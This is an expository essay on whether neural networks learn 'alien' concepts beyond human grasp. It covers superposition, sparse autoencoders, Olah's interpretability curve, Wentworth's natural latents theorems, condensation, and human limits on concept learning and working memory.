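# Alien abstractions and the limits of human comprehension of learned representations

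## What it would mean for a model's concept to be beyond human grasp

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values on examples until the function performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. They design the training, but nobody designs the resulting method. During training, the network learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently, and a person might have grouped them another way. Research on alien abstractions examines how much a network's distinctions can differ from a person's, and in particular whether capable models rely on distinctions that people cannot understand, or can understand only in a cruder form.

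People suspect that some models' concepts are beyond human grasp because networks now do things people cannot. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. They argue that a network which outperforms the tools people have designed for a science probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. That seems right, but people might still be able to learn what the network represents, and good performance alone does not show whether they can.

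### How a network represents its input

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers. The network's layers then revise the list in turn. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the list at first encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a single fixed multiplication turns the list into a score for every possible next token, so the most interesting processing happens in the layers between. The network's internal activity is the numbers at any point in this process, and a representation is a pattern in them that encodes something about the input.

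A feature is one distinction that the network encodes, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activity, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. In this view, the activity h is a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where w₁ is the direction of one feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. This working hypothesis fits many features well, but Sharkey and colleagues cite models with some features that it doesn't fit.

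A neuron, which is a single number inside the network, usually does not stand for one feature and may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The first is the choice of axes. A network with two neurons could give each of two features its own neuron, but it could equally well rotate both features' directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers everything. The second cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

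The smallest case uses one number to represent two features. The network adds 1 when feature A is present and subtracts 1 when feature B is present, so +1 means A, −1 means B, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when A and B occur together, because they cancel and the reading is again 0. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur in one out of ten thousand, so a network loses very little by packing rare features together. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and treating negatives as zero recovers the active feature exactly. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which cannot be distinguished from an input with none of them.

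When one number stores two features, a rule that handles positive and negative readings separately captures about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature. The best straight-line formula captures only 50 per cent, however rare the features are. So a neuron that looks like nonsense is poor evidence for an alien concept, because it may hold two ordinary ones.

### Reading the activity and changing it

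Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to undo the packing. It learns to represent the model's activity accurately as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Nobody chooses these features in advance, so the dictionary could contain distinctions that no one thought to look for.

A learned dictionary of features has well-known gaps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports work from 2024 on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions the amount of data needed to learn rare features and the difficulty of features spread over several layers. The sum of the dictionary's entries also never exactly matches the model's activity. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing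 power. The part that the dictionary leaves out might hold alien concepts or ordinary ones that it missed, and we can't tell which from the size of that part. Also, not every entry is a real feature of the model. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

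To use a probe, a researcher picks a property, labels examples by hand, and trains a simple classifier to read the property from the network's activity. This method can find only concepts that people already have and can define well enough to label. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is there. For instance, a straight-line probe would do badly on the one-number example above, even though both features are present.

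To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene by changing its activity and watching the output. They might give a model the words "the capital of France is", swap in activity saved from the same sentence about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the part they swapped carries something that matters for the choice of city. The experiment doesn't test whatever the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

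### Unnamed, costly and unreachable concepts

A concept, in a person or a model, is a distinction that groups many cases by what matters about them and ignores their other details. If researchers locate a concept that a model relies on and people lack, it could still be very easy for people to learn.

An unnamed concept is one that has no word but that a person could learn from examples or an explanation. For instance, English has no settled word for what happens when two people meet in a corridor, step to the same side, both correct themselves, and meet again, but everybody recognises it. Whether a language has a word for a concept is a poor guide to how hard the concept is to grasp. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the examples of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that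 develops only over time. Each takes a sentence or two to explain in English.

Models have a comparable gap between what they represent and what they can readily report. The Anthropic paper found a small set of representations tied to words that the model is ready to output, and most of the model's features lie outside that set. A person examining the model may easily name a feature that the model would never report, such as one that tracks the length of a line in characters.

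A concept is hard to grasp if people need long training or tools to understand it, or can understand only a simplified, less accurate version. For example, radiologists take years, learning largely from cases, to tell a harmless shadow on a chest X-ray from one that needs treatment. Any short rule they could give a patient would get some films wrong that they themselves get right.

An unreachable concept is one that no person could grasp even with unlimited teaching. Researchers dispute whether any exist, and they have confused the dispute by using the word "alien" in different senses. Hewitt and colleagues use it for chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters, calling them "alien, but learnable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve "alien concepts"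 for those that resist translation into human terms altogether. They also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. The weak form says "most" instead of "everything". They offer no argument for either form and leave the class for others to define.

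Part of the disagreement is about which aids a learner may use. Someone who allows notebooks and computers will call a concept hard to learn where a stricter judge calls it unreachable. No experiment can make the evidence symmetrical, because one successful pupil proves that a concept is reachable, but a pupil who fails after a month of teaching might have succeeded after a decade.

### Four tests of grasping a concept

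All of this assumes we can tell when a person has grasped a concept. The usual sign is a plausible label, which is weak evidence. Sharkey and colleagues complain that their field has commonly mistaken hypotheses about what a component does for conclusions. A person who has grasped a model's concept should be able to name it in words other people can follow, predict when it will be active on new inputs, and predict what changing it will do. They should also be able to use it to draw the same distinction in new cases without the model's help.

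Predicting activity and predicting effects are already standard requirements for an explanation of a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. Being able to use the concept is a requirement on the person rather than the explanation, and it matters most to anyone who hopes to learn from a model.

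A hypothetical feature shows how easily someone can have some of these abilities without others. The feature responds wherever a choice is still open but will soon close, for any reason. The twenty passages that activate it most strongly include "applications close on Friday at noon" and "this offer expires at midnight", so a researcher who reads them labels it too narrowly, as "deadlines", and her colleagues agree.

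She tries to predict the feature's activity on new sentences. She expects it to be active on "the deadline passed in March", but it is inactive because the chance to act has gone. It is strongly active on a sentence about a man smoothing wet concrete, where she expected no activity. Next, she turns the feature up while the model writes a recipe, expecting dates and times. Instead, the model writes that the cook should fix the seasoning now, because it will be too late once the lid is on. Finally, she sorts new paragraphs by hand according to whether they mention dates or clocks, and her groups do not match the feature's activity.

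She could name the feature but do nothing else with it. The concept had no name of its own, and the feature's label named only its most common case. Yet the concept wasn't hard, and one sentence of explanation would let her redo the sorting with few mistakes. An observer who saw only her failures might have thought the concept took a lot of effort to learn, or was beyond human grasp.

Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators interpreted a direction from the examples that most activated it. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which collection of text the examples came from, so an interpretation based on one collection might not hold for another. Conversely, a person could learn to predict a concept's effect without understanding the concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025)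 describes training new words into a model, each tied to some behaviour, and then having the model describe those words in ordinary language. Some of the resulting phrases look odd or unrelated to a human reader but still reliably produce the behaviour. The paper calls them "machine-only synonyms".

### Microscope AI and Olah's curve

One proposal, microscope AI, depends on people being able to learn a model's concepts. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. People would train a model only to predict data, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and then decide for themselves what to do, instead of following the usual practice of letting the model act or asking it for answers. In a comparison Hubinger attributes to Olah, Google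 Translate gives its users translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate implicitly contains. Olah thought that such systems were unlikely to compete with ones that act. Even without competition, people would benefit only from what they could understand, so concepts that were hard to learn would slow the process, and concepts beyond human grasp would go unused.

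The same post contains the best-known guess about how interpretability will change as models improve. It is a hand-drawn curve that plots ease of interpretation against model strength, and Hubinger stresses that it shows his interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The curve starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of a very simple model, such as a linear regression. It then falls because, in Olah's explanation, models of middling strength lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones that only roughly track the real thing. With more capacity the concepts sharpen, and the curve rises until somewhere around human-level performance. After that it falls again, as models move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

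The climb in interpretability was proposed because stronger models seemed to have clearer concepts. Hubinger's example is that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. One pair of networks is weak evidence for a general law, and experimenters have since tested the climb with human subjects. The dip before the climb may not be general either. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reproduces an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the dip exists for language, since single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what happens with images.

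The curve's fall at the right-hand end was a guess, which Hubinger presents as Olah's hypothesis without citing any observations. Hubinger suspected that the fall came from assuming an unaided human reader, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid it. The curve would also fall if every concept were within human reach, but the very useful ones took more and more effort to learn.

A single curve may also not fit all concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay that discusses Olah's chart, argues that the final fall is unlikely for everyday perceptual concepts but very likely for the theoretical concepts of physics and mathematics. There may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Since the ancient Greeks, people have hardly changed their idea of a dog, but they have replaced their ideas of fundamental physics several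 times. On that view, the same strong model could have a concept of dogs that people easily understand and a concept of matter that they find very hard to understand.

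## Mathematical arguments that different learners reach the same concepts

The concept of a dog may have changed so little since ancient Greece because dogs are distinct from other things. If so, any good learner, whether a person or a network, should find the same grouping. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extended this idea far beyond dogs in his natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines claims about the world, people and learners. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where he developed the hypothesis, quotes his statement of it.

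Wentworth claims that most systems have short summaries, because only a small part of the information in a full description of a system matters far away from it. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little except how far the gear has turned. He also claims that these summaries are exactly the high-level concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

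Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, the world might have good short summaries that people don't use, or that a machine with enough computing power doesn't need. But if all three hold, people should be able to pick up most of a model's unfamiliar concepts. Wentworth compares these concepts to snow. People from a tropical island may have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing once they saw some. He makes an exception for very large machines, which might use summaries too big to fit in a human brain.

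### Natural latents

Two models can make the same predictions and still work very differently inside, so matching predictions alone do not show that two learners share concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee one learner's concepts can be recovered from another's.

Two hypothetical learners, Alice and Bob, both model two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Each uses a hidden variable, or latent, to explain why the two parts are related, but their latents may be completely different.

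A latent L mediates between the two parts, X₁ and X₂, if it explains all of the dependence between them. Someone who knows L then learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L). For example, if somebody rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help to predict the later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows the bias.

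A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer could tell from any one of several small patches of the frame.

A natural latent must meet both conditions, mediation and redundancy. Many latents meet only one. For example, if the latent is all of X₁, it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. But this latent is not redundant unless X₂ determines all of X₁, which it usually does not.

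Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, measuring either of two small, well-separated regions gives the temperature, so temperature is redundant. The molecules also collide so chaotically that, once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region doesn't help predict the exact state of the other. So temperature also mediates between the regions, at least to a very good approximation.

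### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, then M determines R. For example, R could be a colour, red or blue, that anyone can read from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The two readings always agree because both are readings of R.

Suppose someone who knows M gives red a probability of p. The two parts are independent given M, so the two readings behave like separate tosses of one weighted coin and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Since the readings never disagree, p must be 0 or 1, which means M determines the colour. The same reasoning works for a variable with more than two values.

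The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that remains, on average, after seeing one of the parts. The mediation error is the information that the parts still share once M is known. The uncertainty about R that remains once M is known is then at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

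In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same majority.

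The exceptions occur when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that a probability of about 0.06. In those cases she is missing about one bit, so on average she is missing about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median with no error.

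The example also shows that translation can work in only one direction. A learner who tracks the bias can nearly always work out the majority, but one who remembers only that heads were in the majority can't recover the bias.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell use this result to answer their original question. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree about X₁ and X₂, and that both their latents mediate between these two variables. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

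Bob's latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines any redundant latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it.

Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could use. X₁ and X₂ are each trivially mediators, so Bob could use either one, and Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each. This makes her latent redundant, and since we already assumed that it mediates, it is natural. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would give her the guarantee unless we also restricted which mediators Bob could use.

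If two latents for the same two parts of the world are both natural, each determines the other. Two learners who each found such a latent would therefore have the same concept, though they might label its values differently.

### What the guarantee covers

If Alice is a person and Bob is a model, the theorem guarantees that the person's natural concept is recoverable from the model's variables. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a particular human concept inside a network. The theorem also seems to apply to networks fairly directly, because a network that reads X₁ and predicts X₂ as well as possible has to pass everything relevant through its internal activity, so this activity mediates between X₁ and X₂.

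The guarantee does not apply in reverse to every concept the model has. Bob's latent could contain the temperature of the gas and the exact position of each molecule in one region. It would still mediate, and Alice could still recover the temperature from it, but she could not recover the positions from her own latent. People can be sure of recovering a model's concept from their own only if the model's concept is natural and their own latent fully explains how the same two parts of the world are related.

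The assumption that both learners make the same predictions is also very restrictive here, even though they need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The best reason to suspect that a model has unfamiliar concepts is that it predicts something, such as the structure of a protein, better than people can, and in those cases the assumption fails. So the theorem is most useful for subjects that people already understand well, and it doesn't show whether models and people share concepts in other subjects.

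"Is a function of" is also a weak relation because it places no limit on how hard the function is to compute. Cryptographers believe that some ways of scrambling a message are easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo, even though the scrambled version completely determines the original. Similarly, a human concept could be a function of a network's activity even if no simple probe could find it, and a model's natural latent could be a function of data that people already have but still be far too complicated for anyone to work out.

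Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be computed from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that quantity. The heights of two brothers don't meet these conditions. They are related through genes and upbringing, but you can't work out those shared causes from either height alone. Wentworth and Lorell say that most of the interesting cases are approximate, and nobody has shown how much of the world has natural latents.

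The claim that learners converge therefore remains a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell argue for it informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. They also cite babies' ability to learn new words from a handful of examples, and signs that separately trained networks have similar representations.

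### Condensation

A learner usually has many concepts at once, some much broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a whole system of concepts together. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk whose clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The set of notebooks is judged only by the total amount of text fetched, and less is better.

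Suppose there are two possible questions, and each answer takes 15 bits to write down, 10 of which are common to both. If a single notebook holds everything, it contains 20 bits, and the clerk has to fetch all 20 even for one question. If each answer has its own notebook, the clerk fetches 15 bits for one question but 30 for both. The best arrangement puts the 10 common bits in a notebook with both tags, and each answer's remaining 5 bits in a separate notebook. The clerk then fetches 15 bits for either question alone and 20 for both, and no arrangement could do better on any of these requests.

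Ordinary data compression minimises only the total length, so a single notebook is enough. Condensation rewards sorting the material into meaningful pieces. Demski's example is a library in which notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on a third about differential equations.

Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches the theoretical minimum for every possible set of questions. He proved that any two perfect arrangements for the same questions must correspond. For any notebook in one arrangement, the notebooks with at least its tags collectively contain the same information in both arrangements. An approximate version holds for nearly perfect arrangements. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook contains everything that the answers share.

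Condensation has some of the same gaps as the earlier theorems. A perfect arrangement is not always possible. Suppose two lights are each on or off at random, and a third is on when exactly one of the other two is on. No two of the lights have any information in common, so with a shared notebook, answering some request would take more bits than necessary. But three separate notebooks use 3 bits to describe all the lights, when 2 are enough. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation an answer takes, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

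The correspondence also depends on both learners answering the same questions. If a model's training rewards it for answering questions people have never asked, the theorem gives no reason to think that its concepts will match theirs.

### How to divide up the world

All these results start from a world already divided into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on the division, and critics of the research programme have argued since 2023 that much depends on it.

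Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint. If we describe them by their two positions, the side is redundant information, because we can tell it from either position. Physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description, only the centre of mass tells us the side, so the redundancy disappears. Relabelling each part separately, say by measuring one position in inches, preserves a natural latent, but switching to a description that mixes the parts can create or destroy one.

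Wentworth answers that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect what is near them, and a creature's senses don't by default blend distant patches of space. This seems reasonable for physical objects such as gears and dogs, but it is less clear what would count as nearness for a model that works on something more abstract, such as legal arguments or the structure of a proof.

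The critics also complained that the earlier theorems held only in infinite limits. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but random noise drowns it out at a great enough distance. The 2025 theorems largely answer this complaint, since they apply to finite systems and come with error bounds. They don't answer the complaint about the amount of computation required, which Wentworth agreed with at the time. By 2023, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no one had run a major experiment on it. He had made some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and replied that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than produce evidence that would stand up to every sceptic.

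### Goals, senses and data

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and one that has never encountered a laptop will not form the concept of a laptop. A system with unlimited memory may not need general concepts at all.

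To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square it is on. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory. Harwood expects the first player to develop concepts of top and bottom, and the second to develop concepts of rim and middle. He thinks that if learners must share the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they converge, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

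Wentworth replied that learners do need similar surroundings to reach the same concepts, but that sufficiently capable ones don't need similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. On his view, each environment has a discrete set of natural concepts. A narrow system may use only some of them, while a very general one needs nearly all. He wrote that "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." A system could avoid them by simulating everything in full detail, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by reasoning incorrectly.

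The game is a slightly unfair test because the colours of the squares are random. No square gives information about another, so there is no dependence for a natural latent to explain. The game does show that a learner's goals can lead it to form concepts even without such dependence. A language model trained to please its users, or a program trained to win at chess, may have many concepts that come from its goals, but we can't determine how many from the theorems.

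Another objection, from 2026, is that what counts as a natural summary depends on the observer and the scale at which they observe the world. It concerns temperature, the usual example given for the hypothesis. To get from molecules to the laws of heat, physicists have to choose how finely to divide up the possible states of a gas, and the molecules do not determine that choice. Also, a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures, though they have almost nothing in common at the smallest scale.

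The point about light does not seem very damaging, since the definition of redundancy allows a different function for each part. The air and the radiation in an oven can both reveal its temperature, in quite different ways. The objection's point about data is harder to answer. The photographs and text used in training come from human instruments and record what people thought worth recording. If networks trained on them have similar concepts, that may reflect the human view of the world more than the world itself. A network trained on simulations of quantum mechanics or on the movements of galaxies might learn different concepts.

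### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes a weaker claim that fits most of the same evidence. It suggests that different learners often reach the same concepts because they have similar data and face similar pressures, and that a change in their design may be enough to break the agreement. The post compares this to sharks and dolphins, which had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. That shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

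Its main example is image recognition. Standard networks agree with people about ordinary photographs, but changing the pixels in a way people barely notice can make them classify an apple as a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained networks to give consistent answers about the same image at several resolutions, and found them much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For instance, the attack that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. So networks did learn a concept of an elephant close to the human one from internet pictures, but only with an extra constraint on how they processed those pictures.

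On this view, natural latents are one source of agreement among several. A reader objected that the post doesn't clearly separate the two hypotheses. Nearly every learner is under pressure to predict well and to save time and memory, and if those pressures are enough to produce a concept, it is natural in the sense that matters to Wentworth. The image networks suggest that these pressures are not always enough. The standard networks were under both, and their concept of an apple seemed to match the human one, but a closer look showed that it was different.

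## Arguments that some useful concepts exceed human minds

The theorems about shared concepts don't cover a model that predicts better than people do, and such a model may need concepts that people lack. It may have more data than any person, different senses, or the ability to combine more facts at once. It also doesn't have to explain its concepts to anyone. Any of these differences could lead to unfamiliar concepts, but some would make the concepts much harder for people to learn than others would.

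### Finer distinctions from more data

A learner with more data can justify finer distinctions. The principle of minimum description length, which the engineer Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as compression. The best theory is the one that minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data described with its help. A new distinction lengthens the theory but shortens the description of the data, because better predictions leave less to record.

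Suppose half of all patients respond to a drug. A doctor could divide them into two equally common types, with response rates of 51.9 per cent and 48.1 per cent. Her theory now contains two numbers instead of one. She can estimate a rate from n patients only to within roughly 1/√n, so writing the extra number more precisely than that would be pointless. The extra number therefore takes about log₂(√n) bits, or half of log₂(n). The slightly better predictions save her about 0.001 bits per patient.

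With 1,000 patients, the distinction saves her 1 bit but uses about 5, so it is not worth drawing. With a million, it saves 1,000 bits and uses about 10. The two amounts are equal at about 6,300 patients.

She also has to describe how to tell the two types apart. If that takes another 200 bits, the distinction is worthwhile only with more than about 209,000 patients. A doctor who saw 20 new patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would see 200,000. A network trained on the records of many hospitals could easily learn from more.

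This distinction would be new to the doctor, but she could learn it in an afternoon, and statisticians with the same records could have found it without a network. The difficulty comes from the number of such distinctions. If their effects simply added up, 500 of them would remove half of the uncertainty about who responds to the drug, while a person who learned ten would remove only 1 per cent. The doctor could understand any one of them, but the few she could use together would predict responses much less accurately than the full set.

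People seem to make a similar trade-off when they learn. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested people on both simple and highly irregular categories and found that description length accounted well for their performance. If so, people and models that follow the same principle may still learn different concepts, partly because they have different amounts of data.

### Other senses, and concepts that nobody has to explain

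In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Some of their examples involve machines with unusual senses, such as an electronic nose, which is an array of gas sensors. A network can learn to recognise smells from how all the sensors respond together over time, and its distinctions might be stable and useful without matching any human sensation.

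But people can have a concept of something they cannot sense, as they do with infrared light. A chemist could learn that a certain gas makes one sensor respond before another. Instruments can often convert a signal into something people can see or hear. Language models are also a poor example for this argument, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts for this reason.

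The need to communicate also limits human concepts. A person's concept usually outlives her only if she can teach it, through speech or a manageable number of examples, which favours concepts that are quick to convey. A network's layers pass long lists of numbers to one another, so its concepts don't have to fit into a sentence. Suppose a network weighs 10,000 small clues to decide whether a remark is sarcastic. Reading out the weights at one per second would take nearly three hours, and no listener would remember them.

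People also have many concepts they can't put into words. Most of us can recognise a friend's walk from across the street, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. The stranger could learn to recognise it by watching the friend for a while. So a concept that can't be stated briefly may be easy to learn from examples, if human perception is good at that kind of pattern.

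A model that learns many subjects together might also connect cases that people keep apart. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. People would probably call it "violated expectations", but that label might be only roughly right. If the real rule were more precise, a person might learn it from more examples, but few people know enough about music, law and programming to judge all of those examples.

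### Complexity and learning difficulty

Psychologists have measured how hard it is for people to learn very simple artificial concepts. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed people drawings of imaginary amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Each feature had two possible values. The participants had to learn which amoebas belonged to a given species.

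Feldman measured the complexity of a concept by counting the mentions of features in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". "Large" has a complexity of 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has a complexity of 4, because no shorter formula describes the same amoebas.

The experiments covered 41 types of concept, with six groups of 20 to 57 people. A computer showed all the possible amoebas, sorted into members and non-members of the species, for 10 to 20 seconds. It then showed them one at a time in random order, and the participant pressed a button to classify each. People made more mistakes as the concepts became more complex, and fewer when the smaller of the two sets of amoebas was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance, leaving the rest to other causes, such as the strategies people used.

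Feldman concluded that a concept's difficulty reflects its mathematical complexity and not a human bias. If this is true in general, the same concepts should be hard for people and models, and a more capable model's concepts would be more complicated than ours but not otherwise strange.

However, the length of a formula depends on the operations available. For example, one concept contains the amoebas that have an even number of three features, such as being large, shaded and round. Its complexity is 10, the highest for a concept with three features and four members, and people found it the hardest of that family in earlier experiments. Its English definition is short because English has the word "even". With 40 features, a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" must mention them at least 1,600 times, but the English definition hardly changes. A concept that is extremely complicated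 for people might therefore be simple for a network with different basic operations, and it might become simple for people too once they had the right word.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to everyday concepts such as "dog", which don't have neat definitions. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's result important but restricted to one kind of concept, and asked how far it would generalise.

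### How many variables people can combine

Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts its central limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Machines have no such fixed limit, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists working memory among the well-known weaknesses of human minds compared with machines.

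An item can contain a lot of information, though. In an example from *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a baker treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg together as a single step. To measure how many variables people can combine, experimenters need problems that people can't break into smaller pieces like this.

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. In a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour, for example, people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference between flavours also depends on whether the cakes have icing. In a four-way interaction, the effect of the icing depends in turn on whether the cakes are low in fat.

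Thirty academics completed sentences describing the interactions shown in bar graphs of made-up data. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

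Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task to 86 students. They compared problems that contained two separate three-way interactions with problems that contained one four-way interaction, which kept the number of bars and the amount of text similar. Each student answered two problems of each kind. Sixty-three students got both three-way problems right, and 50 got both four-way problems right. With four possible answers per problem, only about five students would have got both right by guessing. Four-way interactions were therefore harder but far from impossible, even though the students had known little about interactions beforehand and practised only briefly.

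The text and graphs also stayed on the screen until the students answered, so they didn't have to memorise anything. Their difficulty came from combining the variables, and a notebook that only stored the same information would not have helped much.

A notebook can help if people also use it to work in steps. A graph of a five-way interaction between variables with two values each has 32 bars. A person could subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number remained. That number, reached after 31 easy subtractions, would give the size and direction of the interaction. Mathematicians regularly prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions, so Graeme Halford, who led the 2005 study, seems to have gone too far when he said that people could not understand the world if it were five-dimensional.

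This kind of simplification has a drawback, which *Planning Following Stroke* explains using speed. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it as a single position on a dial. The dial shows the current speed, but not how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. Similarly, the final number in the five-way calculation is easy to remember, but a person can't use it alone to work out what would happen if one of the bars changed.

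If a model's concept combines many variables, people might learn it gradually by treating familiar combinations as single items. This would be harder if the smaller combinations meant nothing on their own. Halford also warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone studying a complicated feature could likewise simplify it and wrongly believe that she had understood it.

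### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that descriptions can't cover every possible distinction in a network. They treat the network as having infinitely many possible internal states. Any set of states counts as a distinction, because a given state is either in the set or outside it. Every description in words, formulas or code is a finite string of symbols, so we could put all possible descriptions in one numbered list, shortest first.

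Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century work shows why this list must leave some sets out. We can pair each description on the list with a different state, then build a new set that includes each paired state exactly when its description excludes it. The new set differs from every described set on at least one state, so no description on the list fits it.

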